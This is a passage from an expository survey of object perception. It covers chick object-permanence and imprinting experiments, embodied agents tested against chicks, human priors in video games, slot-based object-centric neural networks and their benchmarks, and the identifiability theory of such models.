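The second experiment used eight new chicks, four in a "natural" world and four in an "unnatural" one. In both worlds, the object moved behind one of two screens, which sank into the floor up to 20 seconds later. In the natural world, the object was still where it had gone, while in the unnatural world it was always behind the other screen. The two worlds were equally predictable, and over four days each chick saw thousands of these events, all following its world's rule.

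The screens stayed up during the test, so the chicks got no further evidence. A chick that had learned the unnatural rule should have waited at the opposite screen. Instead, all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen the object had gone behind, and the two groups behaved almost identically.

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and acts as an inductive bias. It lets chicks infer more than they have seen, and it prevents them from learning a perfectly regular pattern that conflicts with it. They suggest that the bias may come from the waves of activity that cross the retina before birth, which Spelke also invoked. These waves are connected patches that move along continuous paths, much as objects do. A general learning rule that links neurons firing in close succession could pick up this regularity, and a critical period could then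 make it permanent. If so, object permanence would be innate in the sense of being present at hatching, but the brain would have learned it from data it generated itself.

Chicks may need to see smooth motion to develop object permanence, though they don't need to see objects disappear and return. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place developed impaired object permanence. Their own experiments don't rule out a need for smooth motion, because even the chicks in the unnatural world saw their object move smoothly whenever it was in view. Object recognition also depends on what a chick has seen. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a virtual object that had surfaces learned to recognise it, while chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object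 did not.

It is also unclear what the chicks represent. A chick that headed for the place where its object disappeared would pass the second experiment without representing a hidden object. This rule would fail when a screen carried the object away from the centre, but only the chicks in the first experiment took that test. A chick that followed whatever covered the object would pass both tests.

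Finally, the results come from 16 animals of one species, with only four in each of the two worlds. A chick has to keep up with its mother within days of hatching, so a fixed expectation may help it more than it would help a human infant, who has months to learn. Wood and colleagues leave open whether animals that mature slowly and learn more flexibly have an equally rigid expectation. Every test also used an object the chick had imprinted on, and chicks may track a substitute mother better than they track other things.

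### Artificial agents in the same chambers

Comparisons between animals and machines usually face the objection that the two have had different experience, as Lake and colleagues found with Frostbite. The chick researchers, at Indiana University, removed much of this difference by building virtual copies of the chambers, which they call digital twins, and raising artificial agents in them. In their Newborn Embodied Turing Test, an agent sees the same displays as the chicks, takes the same test, and passes if it behaves as they do.

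Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) began with recognition from new viewpoints in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. Chicks spent their first week with one object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. They then had to choose between this object and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chicks had seen their own object, so on most trials it was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before.

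The 312 agents had small convolutional networks for vision and were trained with reinforcement learning. Their only reward was for novelty, which the researchers measured in three ways. An agent that seeks novelty has no obvious reason to stay with a familiar object, so its failure to do so may reflect its reward as much as its vision. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* by rewarding agents according to how much of their view the imprinted object filled.

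The experiment tested whether chicks could separate an object from its background, which is called segmentation. Chicks spent five days with a single object rotating in front of a single background picture. Because the two always appeared together, a learner that relied only on which features occur together would have no reason to separate them. The chicks then chose between the familiar object and a new one, each shown on either the familiar background or a new background.

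| Measure | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| New viewpoints: time near the imprinted object rather than a blank monitor (chance is 50%) | 88% | 59% |
| New viewpoints: individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| New viewpoints: individuals that recognised the object | 87% | 5% |
| Segmentation: time near the imprinted object rather than a blank monitor | 84% | – |
| Segmentation: individuals that imprinted | 100% | 26 to 30 of every 30, depending on design |
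| Segmentation: recognised the object whatever the background | yes | no design succeeded |

In the viewpoint test, 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, as expected if they were matching pixels. In the segmentation test, nearly all the agents learned to approach their object, but what they learned depended on its background. The basic agents performed at chance when both objects appeared on the familiar background or both on new ones.

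Garimella and colleagues tried larger visual networks, short-term memory, ten times as much training, and an artificial retina that responds only to change and so should pick out a moving object. None of these solved the problem. They also gave agents vision networks that other researchers had trained on huge collections of images or video, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, which Meta built to outline objects. These agents failed too, although parts of the networks separated the object from the background. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had the right features but did not learn which ones to use.

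*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) provides evidence for a similar explanation of the viewpoint results. Pandey, Lee and colleagues recorded what an agent would see as it moved around the virtual chamber and trained networks on these images without labels. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features to tell the two objects apart, using 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges for training and the remaining one for testing. Networks trained with five standard methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where chance is 50%. The best network, with only 10 layers, reached 88.9%.

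Some of this performance came from the structure of the networks. Before any training, the 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network scored 76.1%. But vision transformers, which assume much less about how images are organised, also learned the task when their training treated successive frames as views of the same thing, and they matched or exceeded the chicks. The researchers used up to 80,000 images, which they estimate is about four hours of a chick's experience, so these networks did not need more data than the chicks.

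The classifier had labelled examples of both objects, which no chick gets. Pandey and colleagues therefore added a test without labels, in which a network trained only on the imprinted object redrew both objects, usually the imprinted one more accurately. The agents in the earlier viewpoint test therefore probably failed because they could not turn what they saw into the right behaviour, not because one object in a white room provides too little to learn from. This explanation is less certain for segmentation. When Garimella and colleagues trained a vision network on the chicks' simulated views in much the same way and gave it to their agents, the agents still confused object and background.

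In a later talk from the same group, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence* (March 2026), Samantha Wood put more weight on general learning. She said that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks learn in bodies with the right structure. The abstract includes no scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap in segmentation this would close. None of the recognition tests requires separate records for separate objects, because a chick or network that has only ever seen one object at a time can recognise it with a single undivided code.

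### A platform game in disguise

Experimenters can't raise people in controlled chambers, but they can make people's prior knowledge, such as that ladders are for climbing, useless and measure how much worse they do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a game in which a character climbs ladders, collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

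Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent with no prior knowledge of the world on some of the same disguises, to check that the new graphics had not simply made the game harder to see. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. A standard algorithm still did not come close to solving it in 10 million steps, so they had to use an agent with an added reward for curiosity.

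| Change to the game | People: minutes | People: deaths | Agent: actions needed in the smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | about 4 million |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | – |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects, hiding what they are | 4.3 | 11.1 | no reliable change |
| Textures fill the empty space, hiding where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | no reliable change |
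| Objects have misleading appearances, such as an enemy that looks like a coin | 6.1 | 13.7 | – |
| As with the filled space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | nearly twice as many |
| As with the plain blocks, but decoy blocks cover the platforms, hiding which are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | no reliable change |
| All of this information hidden at once | 20 | 40 | – |

The plain blocks slowed people partly because they could no longer guess the goal. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were blocks. The blocks still stood out, so players could treat each one as a place worth visiting, but the decoys removed this clue. With everything hidden, people wandered almost at random. Many quit even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version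 was.

The agent did about equally well with most of the disguises because it had no prior expectations for them to violate. It did worse when matching platforms no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which tends to treat similar-looking things the same way. This tendency is a prior that the agent's designers built into its structure.

Expectations based on how objects look explain only part of people's advantage over the agent. In an initial comparison on the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so people were still about 600 times as efficient with the disguised graphics. They could see which things stood out and which looked alike, and they knew that things fall and what arrow keys do.

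Dubey and colleagues rank the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring as the most important prior, followed by the idea that similar things behave similarly, then knowledge of what objects are and what one can do with them, and finally knowledge of how to operate particular objects. The top two places are less secure than they look, because the game versions that tested them each added a disguise to one that was already there. Decoys added 3.4 minutes to the version with plain blocks, and the plain blocks had themselves added 2.5. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes to the version with filled space, the same amount that filling the space had added. Measured this way, objects still come first, but by a small margin, and similarity is level with knowing where one can walk or climb.

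"Object" also has a narrower meaning here than in the infant and chick experiments. The decoys make it hard to know which patches matter, but they don't test whether players expect things to hold together or to persist out of sight, as Spelke's principles require.

Dubey and colleagues note that their ranking resembles the order in which infants acquire the same knowledge. Infants have a basic notion of objects by about 2 months, group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months, and become quick and accurate at recognising particular objects only at 18 to 24 months. The resemblance is suggestive, but it covers only a few broad abilities, and the players were adults with years of experience, many of whom would have known that games have goals and that progress usually means moving up or to the right.

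Two other versions of the game show why the size of a slowdown can't show where a prior comes from. Turning the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had almost exactly the same effect, and expectations about arrow keys have to be learned. Adults could also have learned to investigate whatever stands out, since game designers usually make important things easy to see.

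Strong priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, 30 people went straight to the princess, and reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Dubey and colleagues suggest that designers could build useful priors into artificial agents, for instance by steering exploration toward things that stand out, or that agents could accumulate them by learning one task after another.

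## How networks are built to form object slots

The most common way to build a prior about objects into a network is to give it slots. Such a network has an encoder that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, a grouping step that gathers those vectors into a few slots, and a decoder that redraws the image from the slots alone. In most of these networks, the only training signal is how closely the redrawn image matches the original. There are no object labels, so if the slots come to hold objects, it must be because of the network's structure, its data or what it has to redraw.

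### Earlier designs

In 2016, Ali Eslami and colleagues introduced AIR (Attend, Infer, Repeat), which attends to a region, encodes the object there, and repeats this for the next object. As Wu, Hu and colleagues explain in *SlotDiffusion* (2023), AIR's decoder draws each object as a patch in a standard pose and then moves the patch to where the object was.

MONet, from 2019, uses masks of any shape instead of patches. One part of the network masks a region of the image, then a region of what is left, and repeats this until the masks cover the whole image. A second part encodes and reconstructs each region.

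IODINE, from the same year, works on all the slots at once. It starts with a rough guess, redraws the image, compares the result with the original and uses the errors to revise the slots. Repeating this cycle works well but is slow, because every revision requires drawing the whole image. Slot Attention, by Locatello and colleagues, instead revises the slots using the encoder's features, and the decoder draws the image only once, at the end. With eight graphics processors, training took about 24 hours, compared with about seven days for IODINE.

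### Slot Attention, step by step

Suppose the encoder has produced feature vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, each describing one patch of the image and its position. Slot Attention turns them into a smaller set of slots s₁, s₂ and so on as follows:

1. Draw every slot at random from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns in training.
2. Compute a key k(xᵢ) and a value v(xᵢ) for each input, and a query q(sⱼ) for each slot, using three learned linear maps. The score Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D measures how well input *i* matches slot *j*, where D is the length of these vectors.
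3. Divide each input among the slots with a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over the slots.
4. Rescale each slot's shares so that they add up to 1 over the inputs, Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ, and take the weighted mean of the values, uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ).
5. Update each slot with sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ). A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. A further small network can then refine the result.
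6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. Locatello and colleagues use three rounds.

The random start is necessary because all slots share the same weights. Two slots with identical starting vectors would receive identical updates and never separate. Drawing the starting vectors from one distribution also prevents slots from specialising in particular kinds of object and lets users add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects. It still separated the objects well when they ran it with 11 slots on scenes of up to ten.

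Step 3 makes the slots compete. For example, suppose there are three inputs and two slots. The first two inputs are patches of a red ball, with scores of (2, 0) and (1, 0) for the two slots, and the third is a patch of a blue box, with scores of (0, 2). The last column shows ordinary attention, which instead applies the softmax over the inputs, separately for each slot.

| Input | Scores (slot 1, slot 2) | Attention (slot 1, slot 2) | Averaging weights (slot 1, slot 2) | Ordinary attention (slot 1, slot 2) |
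|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, left patch | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.11 |
| Ball, right patch | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.24, 0.11 |
| Box patch | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.07, 0.69 | 0.09, 0.79 |

The first slot's attention to the left patch is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Its attention values for the three patches add up to 1.73, and dividing each by that total gives the averaging weights 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. If the patches had redness values of 10, 8 and 0, the first slot would receive a redness update of about 8.5 and the second about 2.6. The slots have begun to separate, and the next round starts from the updated slots.

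Ordinary attention looks similar in this example, but it behaves differently when two slots match the same input. Suppose the second slot's score for the left patch rises from 0 to 5. In Slot Attention, the first slot's attention to that patch falls from 0.88 to 0.05, because each input's shares across the slots always add up to 1. Under ordinary attention, the first slot's weight would stay at 0.67, and nothing would discourage both slots from describing the same patch. Ordinary attention can also give an input little total weight. In the last column, the right patch gets a total of only 0.35 from the two slots, compared with 1 in Slot Attention.

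*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) describes Slot Attention as a learnable version of soft k-means. K-means is a clustering algorithm that assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Slot Attention works similarly, but learns how to measure similarity and how to update the centres. Like k-means, it doesn't record how much the points in a cluster vary. Two patches with values of 4 and 6, for example, have the same mean as two with values of 0 and 10. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore store each cluster's spread along with its centre. This helped a decoder predict the contents of images more accurately on all six image collections they tried.

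### Drawing each slot separately

The decoder contributes as much to the object bias as the competition does. It copies one slot's vector to every position of a grid, adds information about position, and runs a small convolutional network over the grid. The output is a complete image in three colour channels plus a fourth channel of mask scores. It does this for every slot with the same weights. A softmax over the slots then turns the mask scores into shares for each pixel, and the final image is the blend

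x̂ = Σₖ mₖ ⊙ x̂ₖ

Here x̂ₖ is the image decoded from slot *k*, mₖ is its mask and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The masks also show which part of the scene each slot represents, so researchers use them to judge whether the network has found the objects.

Each slot is small, and the decoder renders it without access to the others. If two slots shared a ball, both would have to store its colour, size and position, as well as the boundary between their halves. A single slot can store the colour, size and position once and needs no boundary. Keeping pixels that predict one another in the same slot is therefore efficient, and Greff and colleagues proposed such a group of pixels as the working definition of an object.

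However, the network is trained only to reconstruct the image accurately, and it can do this fairly well with slots that don't hold objects. On a set of images of Tetris-like pieces, one of Locatello and colleagues' five training runs divided the scene into stripes. The reconstruction error was much higher than it would have been if the run had separated the pieces, so this run had become stuck in a poor solution. With larger slots or more complicated scenes, dividing the image into stripes or blocks may increase the error little or not at all. Theorists have looked for conditions under which accurate reconstruction does guarantee that slots hold objects.

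A network can also learn to group pixels into objects without reconstructing the image. When Locatello and colleagues trained Slot Attention to list the properties of the objects in a scene, its attention learned to separate the objects, even though the labels didn't include their outlines.

### Scoring the masks

The two usual scores for object masks can disagree. FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, measures how well a model groups the foreground pixels into the true objects. It considers every pair of foreground pixels and counts those that belong to the same object and also fall in the same slot. It then corrects the count for chance:

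FG-ARI = (count − expected count) / (maximum count − expected count)

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0, though papers usually multiply by 100.

Suppose a ball and a box cover three pixels each. One slot takes the whole ball and one pixel of the box, and another slot takes the other two pixels of the box. The true objects contain 3 + 3 = 6 pairs of pixels, the slots contain 6 + 1 = 7, and 3 + 1 = 4 pairs share both an object and a slot. There are 15 possible pairs, so the expected number of shared pairs is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The maximum is the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5. FG-ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

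Mean best overlap, or mBO, measures how closely the predicted masks fit the true objects. For each true object, one takes the predicted mask with the largest overlap, divides the area the mask and object share by the area they cover together, and averages the results. The ball scores 3/4 and the box 2/3, so mBO is 0.71. If the first slot's mask also covered four pixels of background, the ball's score would fall to 3/8 and mBO to 0.52. FG-ARI would stay at 0.32 because it ignores the background.

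In 2020, Slot Attention scored an FG-ARI of 98.8 on CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with up to six plain geometric solids. IODINE also scored 98.8, and MONet scored 96.2. A plain network that filled its slots in a fixed order, without competition between them, scored 60.4. This network also had separate vectors, which suggests that the way a network fills them matters too.

These scores are a poor guide to current performance because the scenes were so simple. The network did not depend entirely on colour, since it scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6. But it scored only 69.4 on flat white shapes on a black background, compared with 91.3 on a coloured set of similar shapes.

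### From coloured shapes to photographs

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) traces Slot Attention's failure on photographs to the task of reconstructing pixels. A network can reduce its error quickly by getting the colours roughly right. This helps it separate objects when each one has its own colour, but a person in a striped shirt and blue jeans has several colours, and a green frog on a leaf shares its colour with the background.

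DINOSAUR reconstructs features instead of pixels. The features come from DINO, a large vision network trained on photographs without labels. DINO's features for two patches of the same object tend to be similar even when the patches have different colours. DINOSAUR still groups features into slots, but its training error is ‖y − h‖², the squared difference between the features it predicts, y, and those computed by DINO, h, whose weights stay fixed.

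Seitzer and colleagues found that the target made the difference in this design. When they gave Slot Attention a pretrained DINO encoder but kept pixels as the target, the masks came out as stripes. When they trained an ordinary encoder from scratch with DINO's features as the target, it did about as well as the pretrained one. Features from three other networks trained without labels also worked, so the result is not specific to DINO.

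DINOSAUR's success is only partly due to its built-in structure, because much of the information about objects was already in the DINO features. Clustering these features with k-means gave better masks than Slot Attention did, on both the synthetic scenes and the photographs. DINO's general training had already put the features of patches from the same object close together, and the slots turned these groupings into a list of separate regions.

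The decoder also affects what counts as one object. DINOSAUR can use a simple decoder, which decodes each slot separately, or a more powerful transformer decoder, which predicts the features in sequence from all the slots together. Neither was designed to group by instance or by class, but the simple decoder is better at keeping instances apart, while the transformer tends to put several things of the same kind in one slot, as it might with two zebras. On COCO, a standard collection of cluttered everyday photographs, switching to the transformer raised mBO from 27.7 to 31.6 against true masks of instances, and from 30.9 to 39.7 against true masks of classes.

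### Diffusion decoders

DINOSAUR's decoders produce features rather than images. To reconstruct photographs well enough to edit them, researchers used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Slots guide this process, so a user can delete a slot to remove an object from the scene or add a slot from another photograph.

A powerful decoder that sees all the slots at once can redraw the scene even if the information about each object is scattered over several slots. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (Nguyen, Takida and colleagues, 2026) reports that slots in such models often split one object, merge several or get the boundaries wrong. Its model, CODA, adds register slots to absorb leftover attention that would otherwise interfere with the object slots. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in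 Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) uses a similar extra vector for the background and overall style.

CODA builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on enormous numbers of captioned pictures. This makes it hard to tell how much of its success comes from the slots. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026), in *Slot-RAE*, a model from July 2026, avoid the issue by training the diffusion decoder from scratch. Slot-RAE takes a clean map of features F₀ from DINOv3, a later version of DINO, and mixes it with random noise ε:

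Fₜ = √ᾱₜ F₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. A transformer learns to predict the noise, given the mixture and the slots. A separate frozen decoder can then turn the cleaned features into a picture, but it is not used in training.

The table gives the mBO for instances reported by Chapin and colleagues. VOC is a collection of photographs that often show a single large object. GLASS is another model built on Stable Diffusion, and it also uses automatically generated captions as guidance.

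| Model | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, redrawing pixels | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| DINOSAUR with transformer, DINOv2 features | 43.2 | 33.3 |
| DINOSAUR with transformer, DINOv3 features | 45.2 | 29.3 |
| SlotDiffusion | 50.4 | 31.0 |
| Slot-RAE, DINOv2 features | 45.0 | 29.1 |
| Slot-RAE, DINOv3 features | 50.1 | 32.3 |
| CODA | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| GLASS | 58.9 | 40.6 |

Better features don't help every slot model. Switching to DINOv3 improved Slot-RAE on both collections but made DINOSAUR worse on COCO. Chapin and colleagues suspect that simple decoders can't rebuild the richer features from so few slots. The two models with the most outside training score highest, which suggests that much of the recent progress comes from general training on large collections. The models also differ in other ways, so the table can't show how much of the progress is due to that training. The table also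 leaves out segmenters trained on outlines drawn by people.

Slot-RAE's main advantage is in redrawing and recombining scenes. FID, a common measure, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. Slot-RAE's reconstructions score 10.1, compared with 14.0 for CODA and 21.5 for GLASS. When slots from unrelated photographs are mixed, its score rises to 50.0, still slightly better than 53.6 for CODA and 56.0 for GLASS. Some of that rise is expected because random mixtures of objects are unusual in real photographs, but the mixed images are also clearly less realistic than the reconstructions. Slot-RAE generates an image in 1.35 seconds on a laptop graphics card, while the others take about ten seconds. Its slots can't include anything that DINOv3 doesn't capture, such as very small objects.

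### Following objects through video

In video, each slot also has to stay with the same object over time. In *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021) solved this for simple scenes with SAVi, which carries slots from frame to frame. SAVi first corrects its slots by applying Slot Attention to the current frame. A small transformer then predicts the slots for the next frame, accounting for interactions between objects, and Slot Attention starts from these predictions instead of from random slots. Agents can use similar slot predictors in their world models.

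For video, researchers compute FG-ARI over all frames together, so a slot that switches objects lowers the score even if each frame is divided well. On videos of simple moving solids, Slot Attention, applied to each frame separately, scored 7.3, and SAVi scored 92.8.

SAVi failed on more realistic videos, in which scanned household objects moved in front of photographic backgrounds. Its slots settled on fixed patches or stripes of the frame, as did the slots of two rival models. Kipf and colleagues then trained it to predict optical flow (the direction and speed at which each pixel moves) instead of redrawing the frame. They also gave it a hint about where each object was in the first frame. With a single point per object as the hint, FG-ARI reached 78.3, compared with 32.6 for clustering the motion directly from the same starting points.

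The hints could be off by about 20% of an object's size before performance dropped, and flow estimated by another network worked almost as well as the true flow. SAVi needed flow only during training, so it could still divide a motionless scene into objects. It thus used motion as a training signal for finding objects, much as 4-month-olds use common motion to see a partly hidden rod as one thing. But a network can't learn much from motion about objects that never move. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to real-world videos, with depth as an additional signal.

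These slots do not reliably keep track of the same object through occlusion. Kipf and colleagues found that SAVi could follow an object behind another of similar appearance, but in a heavily crowded scene it lost track of objects and swapped their identities. Step 4 may be one reason. When the ball is hidden, no patch matches its slot well, but this step rescales whatever little attention the slot has, so the slot still receives a full-sized update made from patches of other things. The GRU has to learn to ignore this update, but the reconstruction error does little to train it to do so, because a hidden ball contributes nothing to the picture.

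Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, therefore add a direct incentive for consistency. Their model, SlotContrast, penalises a slot by

−log [ exp(sim(sⱼ, s′ⱼ) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(sⱼ, s′) / τ) ]

Here s′ⱼ is the same slot in the next frame, sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences. The sum runs over all other next-frame slots, including those from other videos. The penalty therefore pushes each slot to resemble its own next state and differ from the rest.

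The penalty includes slots from other videos to prevent a shortcut. SlotContrast starts every video with the same learned set of slots. If the penalty compared slots only within one video, the network could reduce it by keeping these starting vectors far apart, whatever the video showed. But slot 3 must also differ from slot 3 in other videos, and since both start from the same vector, they can differ only by encoding what is in their videos.

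On YouTube videos, SlotContrast scored 38.0 on FG-ARI and 33.7 on mBO, while VideoSAUR, an earlier model that used the same kind of features, scored 31.2 and 29.7. On two synthetic datasets, SlotContrast had a higher FG-ARI than VideoSAUR, but its masks fit less closely. In Manasyan and colleagues' examples where objects were almost completely hidden, VideoSAUR reassigned its slots to different objects, while SlotContrast kept each slot on the same object.

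This is still a modest form of object permanence. The synthetic videos in SAVi's tests lasted two seconds, while Wood and colleagues' chicks had to keep track of an object hidden for two minutes. The penalty also rewards a slot for staying similar from one frame to the next, not for working out where a hidden object has gone.

### Too many slots or too few

Most slot models use the same number of slots for every image, so some images get more than they need. A large object may then be split across several slots, because Slot Attention has no mechanism for merging slots that describe the same object.

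*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes surplus slots using 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors learned from the whole image collection. It runs Slot Attention once and matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps one and discards the rest. It then runs Slot Attention again, starting from the matched prototypes.

On COCO, MetaSlot scored 40.3 on FG-ARI and 29.5 on mBO, compared with 38.6 and 27.7 for ordinary Slot Attention. When Liu and colleagues put it into VideoSAUR, FG-ARI on a set of YouTube videos rose from 49.0 to 67.3. But many of the prototypes correspond to classes, such as trucks, umbrellas or people, so two people in one photograph could match the same prototype if their slot vectors are similar enough. MetaSlot would then discard one person's slot as a duplicate.

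Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, look at where the slots attend instead. If p and q are the attention that two slots give to each patch, their overlap is

Σ pₙqₙ / Σ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

For the two slots in the earlier example, this is 0.41 / 2.59, or about 0.16. The method finds the pair of slots with the largest overlap and merges them if that overlap exceeds a threshold based on the overlaps seen in training. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted by how much attention each had. The process repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds the threshold. Two people standing apart would keep separate slots under this rule, even if they looked alike.

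Merging overlapping slots raised DINOSAUR's mBO for instances on VOC from 44.0 to 47.8, or to 46.0 when applied only after training. Merging also raised mBO for classes from 51.2 to 55.3, while discarding one of the overlapping slots left it at 51.2. The improvement therefore did not come just from having fewer slots, and the discarded slots evidently held information about the object that the remaining ones lacked.

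The method considers only two slots at a time when deciding whether to merge them, so it can miss cases that would be clear from a larger group. Its threshold doesn't adapt to the scene, and it can't add a slot when there are too few. Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave FG-ARI out of their main comparisons because they argue that it favours models that merge too much. On one crowded synthetic dataset, merging raised their FG-ARI from 32 to 64, and they warn that such gains can be misleading.

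### Unstable training

Kirilenko and colleagues report that Slot Attention's unstable training makes its results hard to reproduce. One cause is that training has to trace each error back through every repeated round, and the corrections can grow out of control on the way. Following earlier work, they treat the slots that enter the last round as fixed, so that training traces errors back through that round only. In MetaSlot, Liu and colleagues do something similar and also add noise to the features, reducing it to zero by the last round. The noise lets the slots move between different groupings before they settle, though leaving it out lowered FG-ARI on COCO by only about one point.

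The random starting vectors are another source of variation. SlotContrast replaces them with a fixed set of learned vectors, which helps different slots represent different objects. With a fixed set, however, one can no longer add slots after training simply by drawing more starting vectors from the same distribution.

Longer training can also make the slots worse. Seitzer and colleagues had to stop training SLATE, a 2022 model that reconstructs a compressed version of the image, because its masks got worse until they were no better than Slot Attention's. When they let DINOSAUR's pretrained encoder change during training, its slots stopped focusing on objects. A network's reconstruction error can therefore fall without the network getting better at finding objects.

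### Grouping without slots

Some networks tag each feature with the object it belongs to instead of using slots, so they don't need a preset number of slots. The idea comes from neuroscience, where one proposal is that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony. In 2022, Sindy Löwe and colleagues built an artificial version in which each unit's activity is a complex number. The number's size shows how strongly a feature is present, and its angle shows which object the feature belongs to. In the scene with the red ball and the blue box, "red" and "ball" might both have an angle of 0 degrees while "blue" and "box" have 180. This separates the scene from one with a blue ball and a red box, even though the same four units are active in both. However, a program that needs a list of objects must first sort the features by angle, and a single angle leaves little room to keep many objects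 apart. Slots remain far more common, partly because other networks can use them directly.

### Parts and wholes

Choosing the number of slots for an image is hard because a scene has no single correct number of objects. A car, for example, is also a body, four wheels and a set of windows. Seitzer and colleagues found that whether DINOSAUR splits things into parts depends largely on how many slots it has. A designer who chooses seven slots for COCO is therefore also choosing how finely the network will divide the photographs. Merging and prototypes make the number of slots flexible, but the merging threshold or the list of prototypes still determines how finely an image is divided.

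Hints can set the level of division for each task. One of the objects in Kipf and colleagues' videos was a pair of green toy fists. SAVi followed the pair with one slot when they drew a single box around both fists in the first frame, and with two slots when they drew a box around each. The training videos had labelled only whole objects, so SAVi had not learned this division from labels. Kipf and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal, but they think finding parts on demand is better than making a network represent every level at once. This fits Greff and colleagues' view that the right division depends on the task, but it requires someone to supply the hint.

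Benchmarks can't adapt in this way, because they need one set of ground-truth masks. In SAVi's data, the two fists count as one object. A network that gave each fist its own slot would score lower, even if its next task were to predict what happens when the fists move apart.

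## When objects can be recovered from pixels in theory

A model that reconstructs images accurately is guaranteed to put exactly one object in each slot only under certain conditions. Theorists call this kind of guarantee identifiability. It means that any model that fits the data must have recovered the true underlying variables, apart from harmless differences in labelling, such as the order of the slots.

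### Many codes for the same images

Suppose a set of images shows a ball and a box that move only up and down. Their heights, measured from the middle of the image, are h₁ and h₂. One network stores the two heights. Another stores

a = (h₁ + h₂) / √2 and b = (h₁ − h₂) / √2

and its decoder works out the heights from *a* and *b* before drawing. Both networks redraw every image perfectly. If the heights are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, then so do *a* and *b*, so the statistics of the codes don't favour either network. Yet moving the ball alone changes both *a* and *b*, and neither number belongs to one object.

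Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that each new variable depends on every original factor while the joint distribution stays the same. A learner that sees only images can't distinguish the scrambled version from the original. It needs an inductive bias to prefer one solution, and the data must have a structure that makes that solution the right one.

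To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections, using six methods meant to give each factor its own number. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Most of these images show a single object, so the experiment is about properties such as size and colour, but the theorem applies equally to slots.

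Assumptions about how the factors are distributed, or about how the decoder turns them into an image, can rule out scrambled codes. A common assumption about the distribution is that the factors are independent, but this often fails for objects. A coffee cup makes a table more likely, for example, even though the two are separate objects. Most of the theory about objects therefore restricts the decoder instead.

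### One object per pixel

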